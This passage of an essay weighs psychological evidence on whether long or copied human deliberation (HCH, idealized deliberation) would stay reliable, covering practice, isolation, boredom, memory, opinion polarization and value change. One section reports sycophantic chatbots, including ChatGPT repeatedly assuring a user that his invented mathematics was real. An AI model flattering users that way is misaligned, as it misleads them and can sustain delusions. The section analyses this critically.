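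Standards can shift because of the cases a person has just seen. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges who were less likely to approve the applicants they heard earlier in the day, perhaps because they compared each case with the ones before it. This is the reverse of the parole pattern. In the parole hearings, a judge who had just granted one request was also more likely to grant the next. Neither effect can occur in a copy that has seen no earlier cases, but a copy may still read several answers from the copies below it, and the first answer could affect how it reads the rest. Because all the copies start with the same standards, they should also be more consistent with one another than three students would be, even where those standards are wrong.

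Resetting a copy doesn't remove its incentive to answer fast. The parole judges could save about two minutes by refusing a request, whether it was the first of the day or the twentieth. A copy with a node time limit likewise has a reason to hurry from the start. The Mechanical Turk experiment is mildly reassuring, since people who could have got away with 70 percent accuracy didn't try to. But they were checking things like whether the zebras in a picture had stripes, so carelessness would have saved them very little time.

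### The loss of practice

People also improve with practice, and a copy that is always on its first case gets no practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. They may have remembered some of the dialogues, but they also got faster at labelling new ones during the two weeks.

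The experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, an average of 3.27, up from 2.28. The averages for parents, teachers and teenagers barely changed. There was no answer key, so the longer lists weren't necessarily better. Agreement between annotators rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

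A newcomer may also lack the shared understanding that colleagues have developed. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a psychology PhD student replaced a professor and joined two annotators who had worked on earlier rounds. The student's agreement with them was 0.08 and 0.11, where 0 is chance level. The team settled its disagreements through several rounds of discussion and rewrote the guidelines as a result. Each copy in HCH could read such guidelines but would not remember the discussions behind them.

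For simple tasks the loss is probably small. Many workers on Mechanical Turk needed only a few tasks to learn the job, and their accuracy on the first five predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Harder questions may take longer to learn. If every copy with a two-hour limit spent ten minutes working out how to approach its kind of question, a twelfth of all the thinking time in the tree would go to relearning, or about 185 million hours in a tree of 1,111,111,111 copies.

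The designers could let the person practise before saving their state. Every copy would then start with that experience, along with any bad habits or boredom it had caused. The practice would help only with the kinds of question it covered. Anything a copy learned later would be lost at the reset unless the copy wrote it down for another to read.

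## Isolation, boredom and a mental life of centuries

A person in one long run keeps the skills that a reset would take away, but they also have to work on the same question for years, with no company except what they create. The nearest evidence comes from students left alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, crews who lived in sealed rooms for more than a year, and prisoners in solitary confinement. Some people did badly in each of these settings, but solitude was rarely the only problem. Many also had too little to do, couldn't leave, or were already ill, and a well-designed environment could remove some of these causes. There is no direct evidence about a life of several centuries, only arguments and guesses.

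### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

*Just think* (Wilson, 2014) reported 11 studies of people who spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. Most were students, who sat in a bare room without a phone or anything to write with and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. On average they rated their enjoyment at about 5 on a nine-point scale, and more than half had at least moderate trouble concentrating. In a small comparison at home, people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.87, compared with 3.20 for people who could only think.

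In one of the studies, students felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another, then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who said they would pay, 12 of 18 men and six of 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson concluded that being alone with their thoughts was apparently so unpleasant that it drove many of them to shock themselves.

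Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reexamined the same data and disagreed. The middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so an average of about 5 didn't mean that people disliked thinking. Participants had also rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. When the researchers asked the 18 people who pressed the button why they had done it, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock and four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and the results had surprised them too.

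Later experiments support the curiosity explanation. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested 254 people and adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In one experiment, people could also press a button that did nothing. Anyone who only wanted a distraction could have used that button, but 30 of the 34 participants still gave themselves shocks. In another, the researchers reminded some people of pleasant topics they had listed beforehand and others of their worries. The reminders changed people's mood but had no clear effect on how many shocked themselves.

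The timing of the button presses also suggests that curiosity was a motive. People pressed most in the first few minutes, whereas people trying to escape boredom should press more as they grow more bored. Boredom may still have contributed, since in the first experiment people who were more bored gave themselves more shocks.

These studies are weak evidence against long deliberation. The participants had agreed to be alone, and any discomfort they felt probably came from having no task. A person in idealized deliberation has a task, and can read, write and run programs. The participants' trouble concentrating is more relevant. Wilson gave some of them a few minutes to plan what they would think about, but this barely changed their enjoyment, which averaged 4.97 with planning and 4.94 without. Choosing a topic in advance may not be enough to make unaided thinking pleasant, so the designers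 should at least provide writing materials.

### Crews in confinement

Mars-500 was a simulated flight to Mars held in Moscow between June 2010 and November 2011. Six men lived for 520 days in sealed modules with about as much space as a large house. They did maintenance work, exercised, took part in scientific experiments and staged a landing, and their messages to mission control took as long to arrive as they would on a real flight. All six were healthy volunteers who had trained together, and they all stayed to the end although they were free to leave.

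Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, tested the crew every week. On average the men were fine. Their depression scores stayed very low, rising from 1.5 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission to 3.1 in the third, then falling to 2.8 in the fourth.

Individual crew members differed widely, however. One man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, and his scores reached mild depression in seven of those weeks and moderate depression in one. Another developed insomnia that grew worse as the mission went on. He slept about six and a half hours a day and accounted for 64 percent of the crew's lapses on a weekly reaction test. Two others lost the normal rhythm of day and night. One lived on a 25-hour cycle and the other took long naps, so for a fifth of the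 mission these two were asleep while the rest were awake, or the other way round. Only two of the six had no disturbance.

The men may have felt more distress than they reported. Before the mission, they took a test of how far they exaggerated their good qualities. The man who later reported depression scored lowest. Basner and colleagues pointed out that some of the others may have concealed their symptoms.

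Monotony is a plausible cause of these problems. The men rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter and about 30 in the third, and they slept more and moved less as time went on. Solitude can't explain the problems, because the men had company, and neither can a simple lack of choice. The lack of daylight may explain the odd sleeping patterns. A designer could give a simulated person daylight and interesting work.

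Differences between people would be harder to remove. Basner and colleagues found that stable differences between the six men accounted for 55 percent of the variation in their answers, and that most of the good and bad reactions appeared fairly early. A trial of a few months might therefore identify someone unsuitable for a very long run, but it can't reveal a problem that takes longer to develop.

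Crew members also come into conflict with one another, though in Mars-500 the men reported only eight such conflicts, compared with 41 with mission control. Two men accounted for 85 percent of the reports. Basner and colleagues also describe an earlier Russian simulation in which the crews hadn't trained together and one person left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party.

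People who spend the winter in Antarctica can't leave so easily. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists their main sources of stress, which include a "lack of social variation", monotonous surroundings and too little privacy.

 

Social strain can build up within months, apparently without making people ill. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* followed Antarctic crews through a winter. The share reporting at least moderate conflict in their relationships rose from 29.6 percent in the first month to 73.0 percent by the sixth, and the share who thought the team was at least moderately cohesive fell from 96.3 to 58.3 percent. Scores on the main depression and anxiety scales didn't change, although another questionnaire found more tension and anger.

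Christiano's answer to loneliness in the 2012 proposal was that the person would create a community. A small community that never changes could have the same problems as an Antarctic station's crew, and its members might be less willing to correct one another's mistakes after a few bad years. A larger society with newcomers and more privacy would probably do better.

Longer stays also tend to go worse. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, notes that Antarctic summer crews, who stay for two to five months, had much better moods than winter crews, who stay for 10 to 12. But summer crews also get daylight and work outdoors, so the length of the stay may not be the reason.

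### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. They have little to do and no choice about being there, and many were mentally ill before they arrived. *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018) describes research since the early nineteenth century as "strikingly consistent" in finding harm, but one large study did not find harm.

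O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010), in *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, expected isolation to harm prisoners psychologically, and to harm mentally ill prisoners fastest. They followed men who spent about 23 hours a day alone in a Colorado prison. They compared them with men who had returned to the general prison population, most of them after the same kind of disciplinary hearing. Both groups included men with and without mental illness, and the study also followed a group in a psychiatric prison. Of the 302 men approached, 270 agreed to take part, and they completed psychological tests about every three months for a year.

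The isolated men had many symptoms, but so did most of the men in the comparison groups. All the groups improved, mainly between the first and second tests, and then stayed about the same. Overall, 20 percent of the men improved and 7 percent got worse. Mentally ill men did not deteriorate faster in isolation than the others did.

The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian thought the results were worthless, mainly because they relied on what prisoners said about themselves. *“Fatal Flaws” in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (Grassian, 2010) argues that admitting weakness is dangerous in prison, and that the men believed the study was about how well they were adjusting. The prison's own records seemed to differ from the prisoners' accounts. They listed 37 psychiatric crises, such as self-harm or psychotic symptoms, among 59 mentally ill men in isolation, but only three among 33 mentally ill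 men in the general population. Grassian put the probability of this difference arising by chance at about one in 5,000.

That calculation probably overstates the certainty of the result, because one person can have many crises. In the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017), one of the study's researchers replied that a single man with a long history of self-harm accounted for numerous episodes. The researchers had also counted some crises in which a clinician mentioned only past hallucinations. About twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as in isolation, which more likely reflects who goes to a psychiatric prison than what happens there. Counting people instead of episodes, ten mentally ill men in isolation (20 percent) had a crisis, compared with two in the general population (8 percent). The difference still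 points towards harm, but the numbers are small.

The same researcher accepted other criticisms. Some men moved between isolation and the general population during the study, which would make the groups look more alike. The isolated men had also spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test. Men in the comparison groups had often waited for their hearings in punishment cells too, so everyone may have been doing unusually badly when first tested, and some of the later improvement may be recovery from that.

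Pooling the studies hasn't ended the disagreement. Morgan, Gendreau and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative syntheses of the effects of administrative segregation on inmates' well-being*, tentatively concluded that this kind of isolation may do no more harm than ordinary imprisonment. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, objected that between 48 and 67 percent of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms in that analysis came from the Colorado study. Their own analysis combined five studies with 4,517 prisoners and gave the Colorado study no more weight than the others. It found that symptoms were 0.45 standard deviations worse in prisoners who had been in isolation than in those who hadn't (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61). If symptoms follow a normal curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about 67 percent of the others.

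Prior illness explains some of this difference but probably not all of it. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of going into disciplinary confinement as other prisoners. But when Luigi and colleagues left out a sample made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners, the effect rose to 0.51, whereas it should have shrunk if illness were the whole explanation. They also describe a study of 229,274 people released from prison, in which those who had been in isolation were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year, after adjustment for earlier mental health treatment and many other differences.

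Solitary confinement probably harms people, but how much depends heavily on the conditions. Colorado prisoners could earn a television and more family visits, and the study's researchers warned against applying their results to harsher prisons. Luigi and colleagues suggest that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as the isolation does. None of the studies can separate the effects of solitude from those of idleness, mistreatment and lack of choice. An ideal environment would have no hostile staff and plenty to do. People who choose silence for a week or two on a retreat are also in a very different position from prisoners.

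Choice may be harder to preserve than the other comforts. The run ends only when the person answers, so someone desperate to stop before they have finished would have to either stay or give a bad answer, and might then feel less like a volunteer. Isolation may also change what people believe without making them unhappy, which mood questionnaires wouldn't detect.

### Whether a very long life must become unbearable

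A run of only one century would be about 70 times as long as Mars-500. If one person did all the thinking in the ten-level tree described earlier, at two hours per node, the run would be about 178,000 times as long as Mars-500. We know little from experiments about runs of these lengths, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone could bear to live forever.

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that people could not live for centuries without losing interest in life. The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir and stays 42 for 300 years. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

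Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give someone a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel can be a desire of this kind. Wanting a comfortable bed usually isn't, because a person wants one only on the assumption that they will be alive to sleep in it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has reason to want an endless life only if the one living it will still be them, and if that life will satisfy the categorical desires they have now.
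2. Over an endless life, their character and categorical desires either stay much the same or change completely.
3. If they stay the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened, and the person will be unbearably bored.
4. If they change completely, the later life has too little connection with what the person wanted when they hoped to survive.
5. So nobody has good reason to want an endless life, because it would become either unbearably dull or no longer their own.

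The third premise is a prediction about human psychology, and Williams's only evidence for it was a character in a play. It is still a reasonable conjecture, because someone could keep meeting new people and reading new books for centuries yet react to them all in the same few ways.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures can be repeated indefinitely. People return to good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives, and they can go on enjoying them if they leave enough time in between. Other pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can, are satisfying only once. Fischer also thought it unfair to demand that an endless life never be boring, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living.

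In Fischer's distinction, answering a question is more like climbing the mountain, because a person can't discover the same answer twice. The pleasure of working on hard problems may last much longer if there are new problems to work on. Meals and music could make the rest of the day pleasant without keeping the person interested in the question.

In *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew on psychological research and distinguished situational boredom, such as boredom with a dull lecture, which ends when the lecture does, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds nearly everything dull. Williams needs habitual boredom for his conclusion, but the research connects it with temperament and difficulty engaging with things, and gives little reason to think that it comes from having done too much. Mars-500 is consistent with this, since six men lived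 in the same monotonous rooms and reacted differently from early on.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa show that Williams hasn't proved that boredom is inevitable. It might still happen, but the psychological research can't establish whether it would, because everyone studied had an ordinary lifespan. Temperament might explain why one 40-year-old is more bored than another, while length of life would matter only after 300 years.

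The argument also weakens if the life has an end. Williams's third premise is only that boredom arrives eventually, so a run of 50 or 500 years might finish before it does. A task also helps, because it gives the person a categorical desire that could last as long as the task. Williams considered a life of intense intellectual inquiry and objected that someone who lost themselves in it completely would no longer be living a life that was recognisably theirs. That is a reason not to want such a life for oneself, but it is less of a problem for the people relying on the answer, as long as the person's judgment and values survive.

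But the 2012 proposal doesn't set an end date, so a bored person may end the run by accepting the first answer that seems good enough. A fixed date would remove the temptation to finish early, but might make the person feel trapped. *Human social isolation and stress* describes an experiment in which people who expected 20 days of isolation reported more anxiety and stress than people who expected four. An end date several centuries away might therefore do little to reassure the person.

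The fourth premise is more worrying for idealized deliberation than boredom is. A person might avoid boredom by gradually coming to care about different things. They could be perfectly happy, so anyone watching for distress would see no problem, but the AI would end up following the values of a person nobody had chosen.

### Rigidity and memory

Minds might also become less flexible as they gain experience. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future society of emulated people, who wouldn't have to age physically because their computers could be repaired or replaced. Hanson still expected them to become more rigid as they experienced more life, and eventually to give up their jobs to copies with less experience.

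Hanson based part of his reasoning on ordinary ageing. Older people tend to know more but find it harder to learn unfamiliar skills, and he suspected that physical decay causes only some of this difficulty. He compared minds to large computer programs, which become harder to change as programmers adapt them to particular needs, until it is easier to write a new one.

Hanson's claim is conjecture. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and in living people experience and physical ageing increase together, so it is hard to tell which causes the decline. A mind also may not resemble old software in the relevant way. If Hanson is right, someone who deliberates for centuries could keep learning while becoming less able to reconsider what they decided in the first few decades. They might not notice, because an opinion they can no longer change can feel the same as one they have tested well.

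The person could ask for help from a copy of themselves saved in, say, the tenth year. This copy would be more flexible, but it wouldn't know the arguments of the following centuries, and the older person would have to take criticism from someone who knew much less. The copy would be most useful for checking particular steps that it could learn quickly.

Memory might set another limit. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that a person retains about a billion bits of information over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. He used experiments on tasks such as reading and recognising pictures to work out how fast people store information, and allowed for what they forget. If we spread the total evenly over 70 years, we get

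10⁹ bits / 70 years ≈ 14 million bits per year.

At this rate, a person would retain 14 billion bits in 1,000 years, and about 3.6 trillion in the 253,500 years that would match the ten-level tree.

Any claim about when a human brain would fill up is a guess. A common rough estimate is that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each could store one bit, there would be room for 3.6 trillion bits nearly 28 times over. This calculation is weak evidence, because many memories may share the same synapses and nobody knows how much a brain can learn before new memories begin to damage old ones. Landauer's figure has some experimental basis, but it estimates how much people do remember, not how much they could. Designers might enlarge an emulation's memory, but they would then be altering the mind whose judgment they wanted to preserve.

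A person whose memory was full might forget more, as everyone already does. In their 5,000th year they could look up what they had concluded in their 200th and read the reasons they wrote down. But they might not remember finding those reasons convincing, and checking them all again could take another few centuries. They would have to trust the notes of a past self they no longer remembered, much as a copy in HCH has to trust an answer from another copy.

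## How thinking alone changes opinions

Someone who returns to an old conclusion may hold it more strongly than before, even though they have learned nothing new. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that a minute or two of thinking can be enough to have this effect. The changes are usually small, and thinking for longer sometimes reverses them. Hearing somebody else repeat one's own view may have a similar effect. This is a particular concern for HCH because a copy can consult only copies of itself.

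### From a mild opinion to a stronger one

The psychologist Abraham Tesser proposed an explanation that Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, reviews along with later work. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person starts with a mild opinion, such as liking a new colleague.
2. When they think about her, they go beyond what they know. If she is friendly and punctual, they may infer that she is also honest.
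3. Most of these inferences agree with the original opinion. The person also reinterprets or forgets facts that don't fit.
4. They now have more reasons to like her and fewer reasons not to, so they like her more.

Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tested part of this account on 64 students. Each student read descriptions of imaginary people, each made up of four or eight adjectives, and rated each person from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). The experimenters picked four people whom the student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student read each description again, spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge questions, and then rated the person again.

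After 90 seconds of thinking, 52 percent of the opinions had become more extreme, compared with 39 percent after the quiz. The whole difference came from the four-adjective descriptions. For these, opinions moved 0.53 points further from neutral on a 15-point scale after thinking, and 0.34 points back towards it after the quiz. With eight adjectives, opinions in both groups moved about 0.13 points back towards neutral. Across both kinds of description, thinking made opinions more extreme by an average of about 0.2 points.

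Tesser and Cowan had predicted this pattern, because a short description leaves more room to fill in the rest. But when the students listed their thoughts about each person, those who had spent the time thinking did not list more that agreed with their opinion. Tesser and Cowan blamed the measure, partly because making the list gave everyone more time to think. Their evidence for the third step is therefore indirect.

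Later experiments support the idea that guessing beyond the facts is part of the cause. In *Effects of biased extrapolation on attitude extremity* (2023), people who inferred further traits of a social group from known ones developed more extreme attitudes than people who only reviewed the known traits. Lu suggested that people may later mistake such inferences for things they learned. Someone who deliberates for years would have many chances to make this mistake, unless their notes recorded which claims were guesses.

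### How far the effect goes

Tesser and Conlee found in 1975 that the longer people thought, the more likely their opinions were to become more extreme. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that this effect reversed when people had too much time. They had trouble coming up with further thoughts, which made them less confident in the thoughts they already had. Someone deliberating for centuries might run out of easy arguments in the same way. Or they might keep finding new ones by reading and talking to others, and could end up with extreme opinions on every subject. We can't learn which would happen from experiments that last a few minutes.

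Lu describes several other limits. In one experiment, thinking made women's opinions about fashion more extreme, but not their opinions about football, and the reverse was true for men. This suggests that people need an existing framework of beliefs to build on. Another researcher found that people with simpler frameworks sometimes had more extreme opinions. Later work suggested that a complex framework strengthens the effect only in people who are committed to it. The effect is weaker when people have the thing they are judging in front of them, when their values conflict, or when they expect to have to defend their opinion.

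In idealized deliberation, some of these conditions would favor opinion change and others would limit it. A philosopher who has spent decades on one theory has both the framework and the commitment, and can't inspect a just society the way they could inspect a painting. But hard moral questions usually involve conflicting values, which should limit how far the philosopher's opinions shift.

Thinking may also move people's opinions towards the ones they wish they held. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023) had students read an interview with a politician and list three good and three bad things about her. The students then learned whether she shared their politics, and rated how much they liked her and how much they wanted to like her. After that, they only reviewed their earlier thoughts. How much they wanted to like her predicted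 how their opinion of her changed during this review, and the pattern appeared in five datasets. Someone who hopes that a theory is true, or that their deliberation is finished, might drift towards believing it while apparently only checking their work.

Restating a view might also strengthen it. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) argued that repeatedly expressing an attitude should make it more extreme and quicker to come to mind. This could be a problem for someone who relies on written summaries, because each summary may repeat the conclusion.

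Some evidence also goes against the general claim. Van Dessel, De Houwer and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Scientific Status and Limitations*, used a large online dataset in which people rated their gut feelings and, on reflection, their actual feelings about pairs of subjects such as Democrats and Republicans. The ratings made on reflection were slightly less extreme than the gut ratings (β = −0.07). Nobody controlled how long participants thought, so the result doesn't refute Tesser, but it suggests that reflection doesn't generally push people to extremes.

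### Mixed evidence and the feeling of being more convinced

Deliberators also read evidence, and they might use it to strengthen what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 48 Stanford students, half for capital punishment and half against, read about two invented studies. One concluded that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the original figures. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Judging evidence by whether it suits one's opinion is called biased assimilation. Supporters then reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

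The weakness of the 1979 study is that Lord and colleagues asked people how their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern, with reported shifts of 2.6 and 3.1 points. But they note that no replication that measured opinions before and after had found people moving apart. They also randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for each side, which the 1979 study hadn't done. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

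Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured both reported and actual changes in belief among 662 students, who read two invented studies about whether violent video games cause aggression. Those who already believed in the effect reported becoming slightly more convinced, but their average belief fell from 2.42 to 2.02 on a scale from −5 to 5. The sceptics reported becoming more sceptical, but their average rose from −0.97 to −0.65. Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact, since people who give a high or low answer once tend to give a more average one the next time. Even so, both groups were wrong about which way their answers had moved.

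People may not care enough about video games to defend their opinions about them, so *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) asked people for their most deeply held political positions and used GPT-3 to write arguments about those positions. In three experiments with calm arguments, people either didn't change or became more moderate. In two others, the arguments harshly attacked their positions, and people became more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* similarly concludes that mixed evidence sometimes polarizes people, but not often.

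This is fairly encouraging for a person who deliberates with access to a library. The same studies also give reason to doubt the person's own account of how their mind changed. They could record a numerical rating of each important belief every month and compare the ratings later instead of trusting their memory.

### Isolation and persuasion

Christiano's 2012 proposal would cut the deliberator off from the real world, and some experiments from the 1950s suggest that isolation makes people easier to persuade. Psychologists at McGill University paid male students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, so that they could see and feel very little. Those who listened to recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real changed their views more than students who heard the same talks under normal conditions.

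Researchers have offered two explanations for why sensory deprivation would make people easier to persuade. Deprived people may be so hungry for information that they pay more attention to whatever they get, or they may find it harder to think of counterarguments. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, describes earlier support for the effect as "impressively consistent". But in its own experiment, deprivation did not make people easier to persuade. The topic was a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people rarely hear anyone question it. The result is a problem for the first explanation, which predicts more persuasion on any topic. It fits the second better, because people who have never had to defend a belief have few counterarguments to lose.

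The effect may well be real for people in a dark, silent room, but the evidence comes from before researchers preregistered their studies. Ego depletion also had consistent support until large preregistered tests failed to find it. A deliberator with daylight, books and company isn't deprived in this sense. A copy in a bare room whose only input is a few messages from other copies is somewhat closer to being deprived, though it would be there for hours rather than days. If the information-hunger account is right, the copy might give those messages too much weight.

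### The partner who agrees

When a copy in HCH asks another copy for a second opinion, it may hear its own assumptions repeated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a conclusion is right, and asks an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time and makes independent mistakes. If the adviser agrees, the chance rises to

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 84 percent.

If the adviser is a copy who would make exactly the same mistake, the chance stays at 70 percent. The person knows the adviser is a copy and could allow for this, but the agreement might still feel like confirmation. In experiments described in *Where Did This Thought Come From?*, people relied more on thoughts they believed were their own, and more on outside thoughts when the source seemed valid. People might see a trusted copy's thoughts as both their own and from a valid source.

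Nobody has tested people with copies of themselves, so the nearest evidence is research on sycophantic chatbots, which agree with users even when they shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict with someone and read a response that either endorsed their actions or was closer to what most people thought. In the other, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who got flattering responses were less willing to repair the relationship.

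That comparison doesn't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or the other response made them more conciliatory. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and in two studies also with one that challenges the user. As its title suggests, flattery also worsened people's experience of dealing with each other. If copies had a similar effect, someone who had spent years with agreeable versions of themselves might have less patience for anyone who disagreed.

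The evidence on opinions themselves is mixed. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic chatbots made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme, a finding that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) builds on. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a preregistered experiment in which GPT-4 tried to either strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people. The conversations did not strengthen their views and made them less confident in their beliefs, an effect that lasted up to 21 days. The results may differ because hearing arguments for one's own side is different from hearing that one is right, or because the effect depends on the model and the topic.

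A partner can also mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a task in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot gave feedback that confirmed their current guess. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and the person's guess is "even numbers rising by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both, so a partner who offers only examples like this gives the person no chance to find the mistake. A copy who shares the guess would tend to think of the same examples.

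Case reports describe much more serious effects. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. He stopped believing it after he described the discovery to a different company's chatbot, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

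Cases like this show that a long, agreeable conversation can accompany a delusion, and they suggest how it might sustain one. They can't show how often this happens, or how many of the people involved would have become deluded anyway. The experiments can establish causes, but they involve short conversations and modest changes of opinion, and it would be unethical to try to give volunteers a delusion. A person who asks a copy for a reality check would be in the position Brooks was in before he tried the second chatbot, except that a copy has no built-in tendency to flatter, and a self-critical person's copies would be self-critical too.

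### What a solitary thinker can do about it

The most promising remedy for someone working alone is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told students to ask themselves, while reading a study, whether they would have judged it the same way if the result had been the opposite. This reduced biased assimilation, whereas telling students to be fair and unbiased did not. To follow the instruction, a person must be able to imagine the opposite result clearly.

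*Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005) describes research suggesting that analysing one's reasons makes attitudes less extreme, while merely thinking makes them more extreme. The effects may depend on personal traits, such as how dogmatic someone is. Someone designing a long deliberation could easily ask for reasons with every answer.

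Having to explain how something works is a less reliable remedy for extreme opinions. In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about a policy after trying to explain in detail how it would work, apparently because they noticed how little they understood. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 people, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. Explaining may still help someone find a gap in an argument.

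The effect of having to justify one's views depends on who is listening. Philip Tetlock found in 1983 that people thought about an issue in a more complex way when they had to justify their views to someone whose opinion they didn't know. When they knew the listener's opinion, they tended to move towards it. A copy in HCH has to answer to the copy above, whose opinions it knows very well because they are its own. People who have already committed to a view may also spend their effort defending it.

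The person could assign one copy to argue for a conclusion and another to argue against it. This would be better than asking both for their honest opinion, since it forces them to look for different arguments. But neither copy would know anything the original person didn't know when the designers saved their state, and both might overlook an objection that a stranger could easily raise. A tree made only of copies has no strangers, but the 2012 proposal also lets the person run emulations of other people. The experiments by Velez and Liu suggest that calm disagreement from these people would be more useful than hostility. The person would still have to invite people who disagree with them and keep listening after the first few arguments.

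## Value change over years, and when it counts as drift

A few minutes of thought can strengthen an opinion, but over years people also come to care about different things. Psychologists have followed the same people's values for as long as 26 years and their personalities for as long as 63. Adults' values usually change slowly, but the changes can add up over a lifetime. We can't infer from these studies how much of a person's values would survive a thousand years of deliberation, or which changes are mistakes. There may be no neutral way to decide which are mistakes.

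### From one decade to the next

Much of the research uses a framework by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. People who care a lot about power, for example, tend to care less about universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of strangers.

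Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured nine of these values seven times between 2008 and 2020 in 1,599 Dutch people, who were between 16 and 84 at the start. To see how stable a value was, they ranked everyone by how much they cared about it, ranked them again later, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If nobody ties, this rank-order correlation is

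r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of people and d is how many places each person moved. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place, around 0 if the first ranking says nothing about the second, and −1 if the order reverses. If two neighbours in a group of five swap places, r is 0.9.

The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive measurements, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. Most of the drop from 1 therefore appeared within the first one to three years, and another decade added little. This is probably because people answer a short questionnaire slightly differently each time, which lowers every correlation, however short the gap. That is more likely than people's values changing a great deal in two years and then nearly stopping. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian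 study that found correlations as low as 0.26 after only two years.

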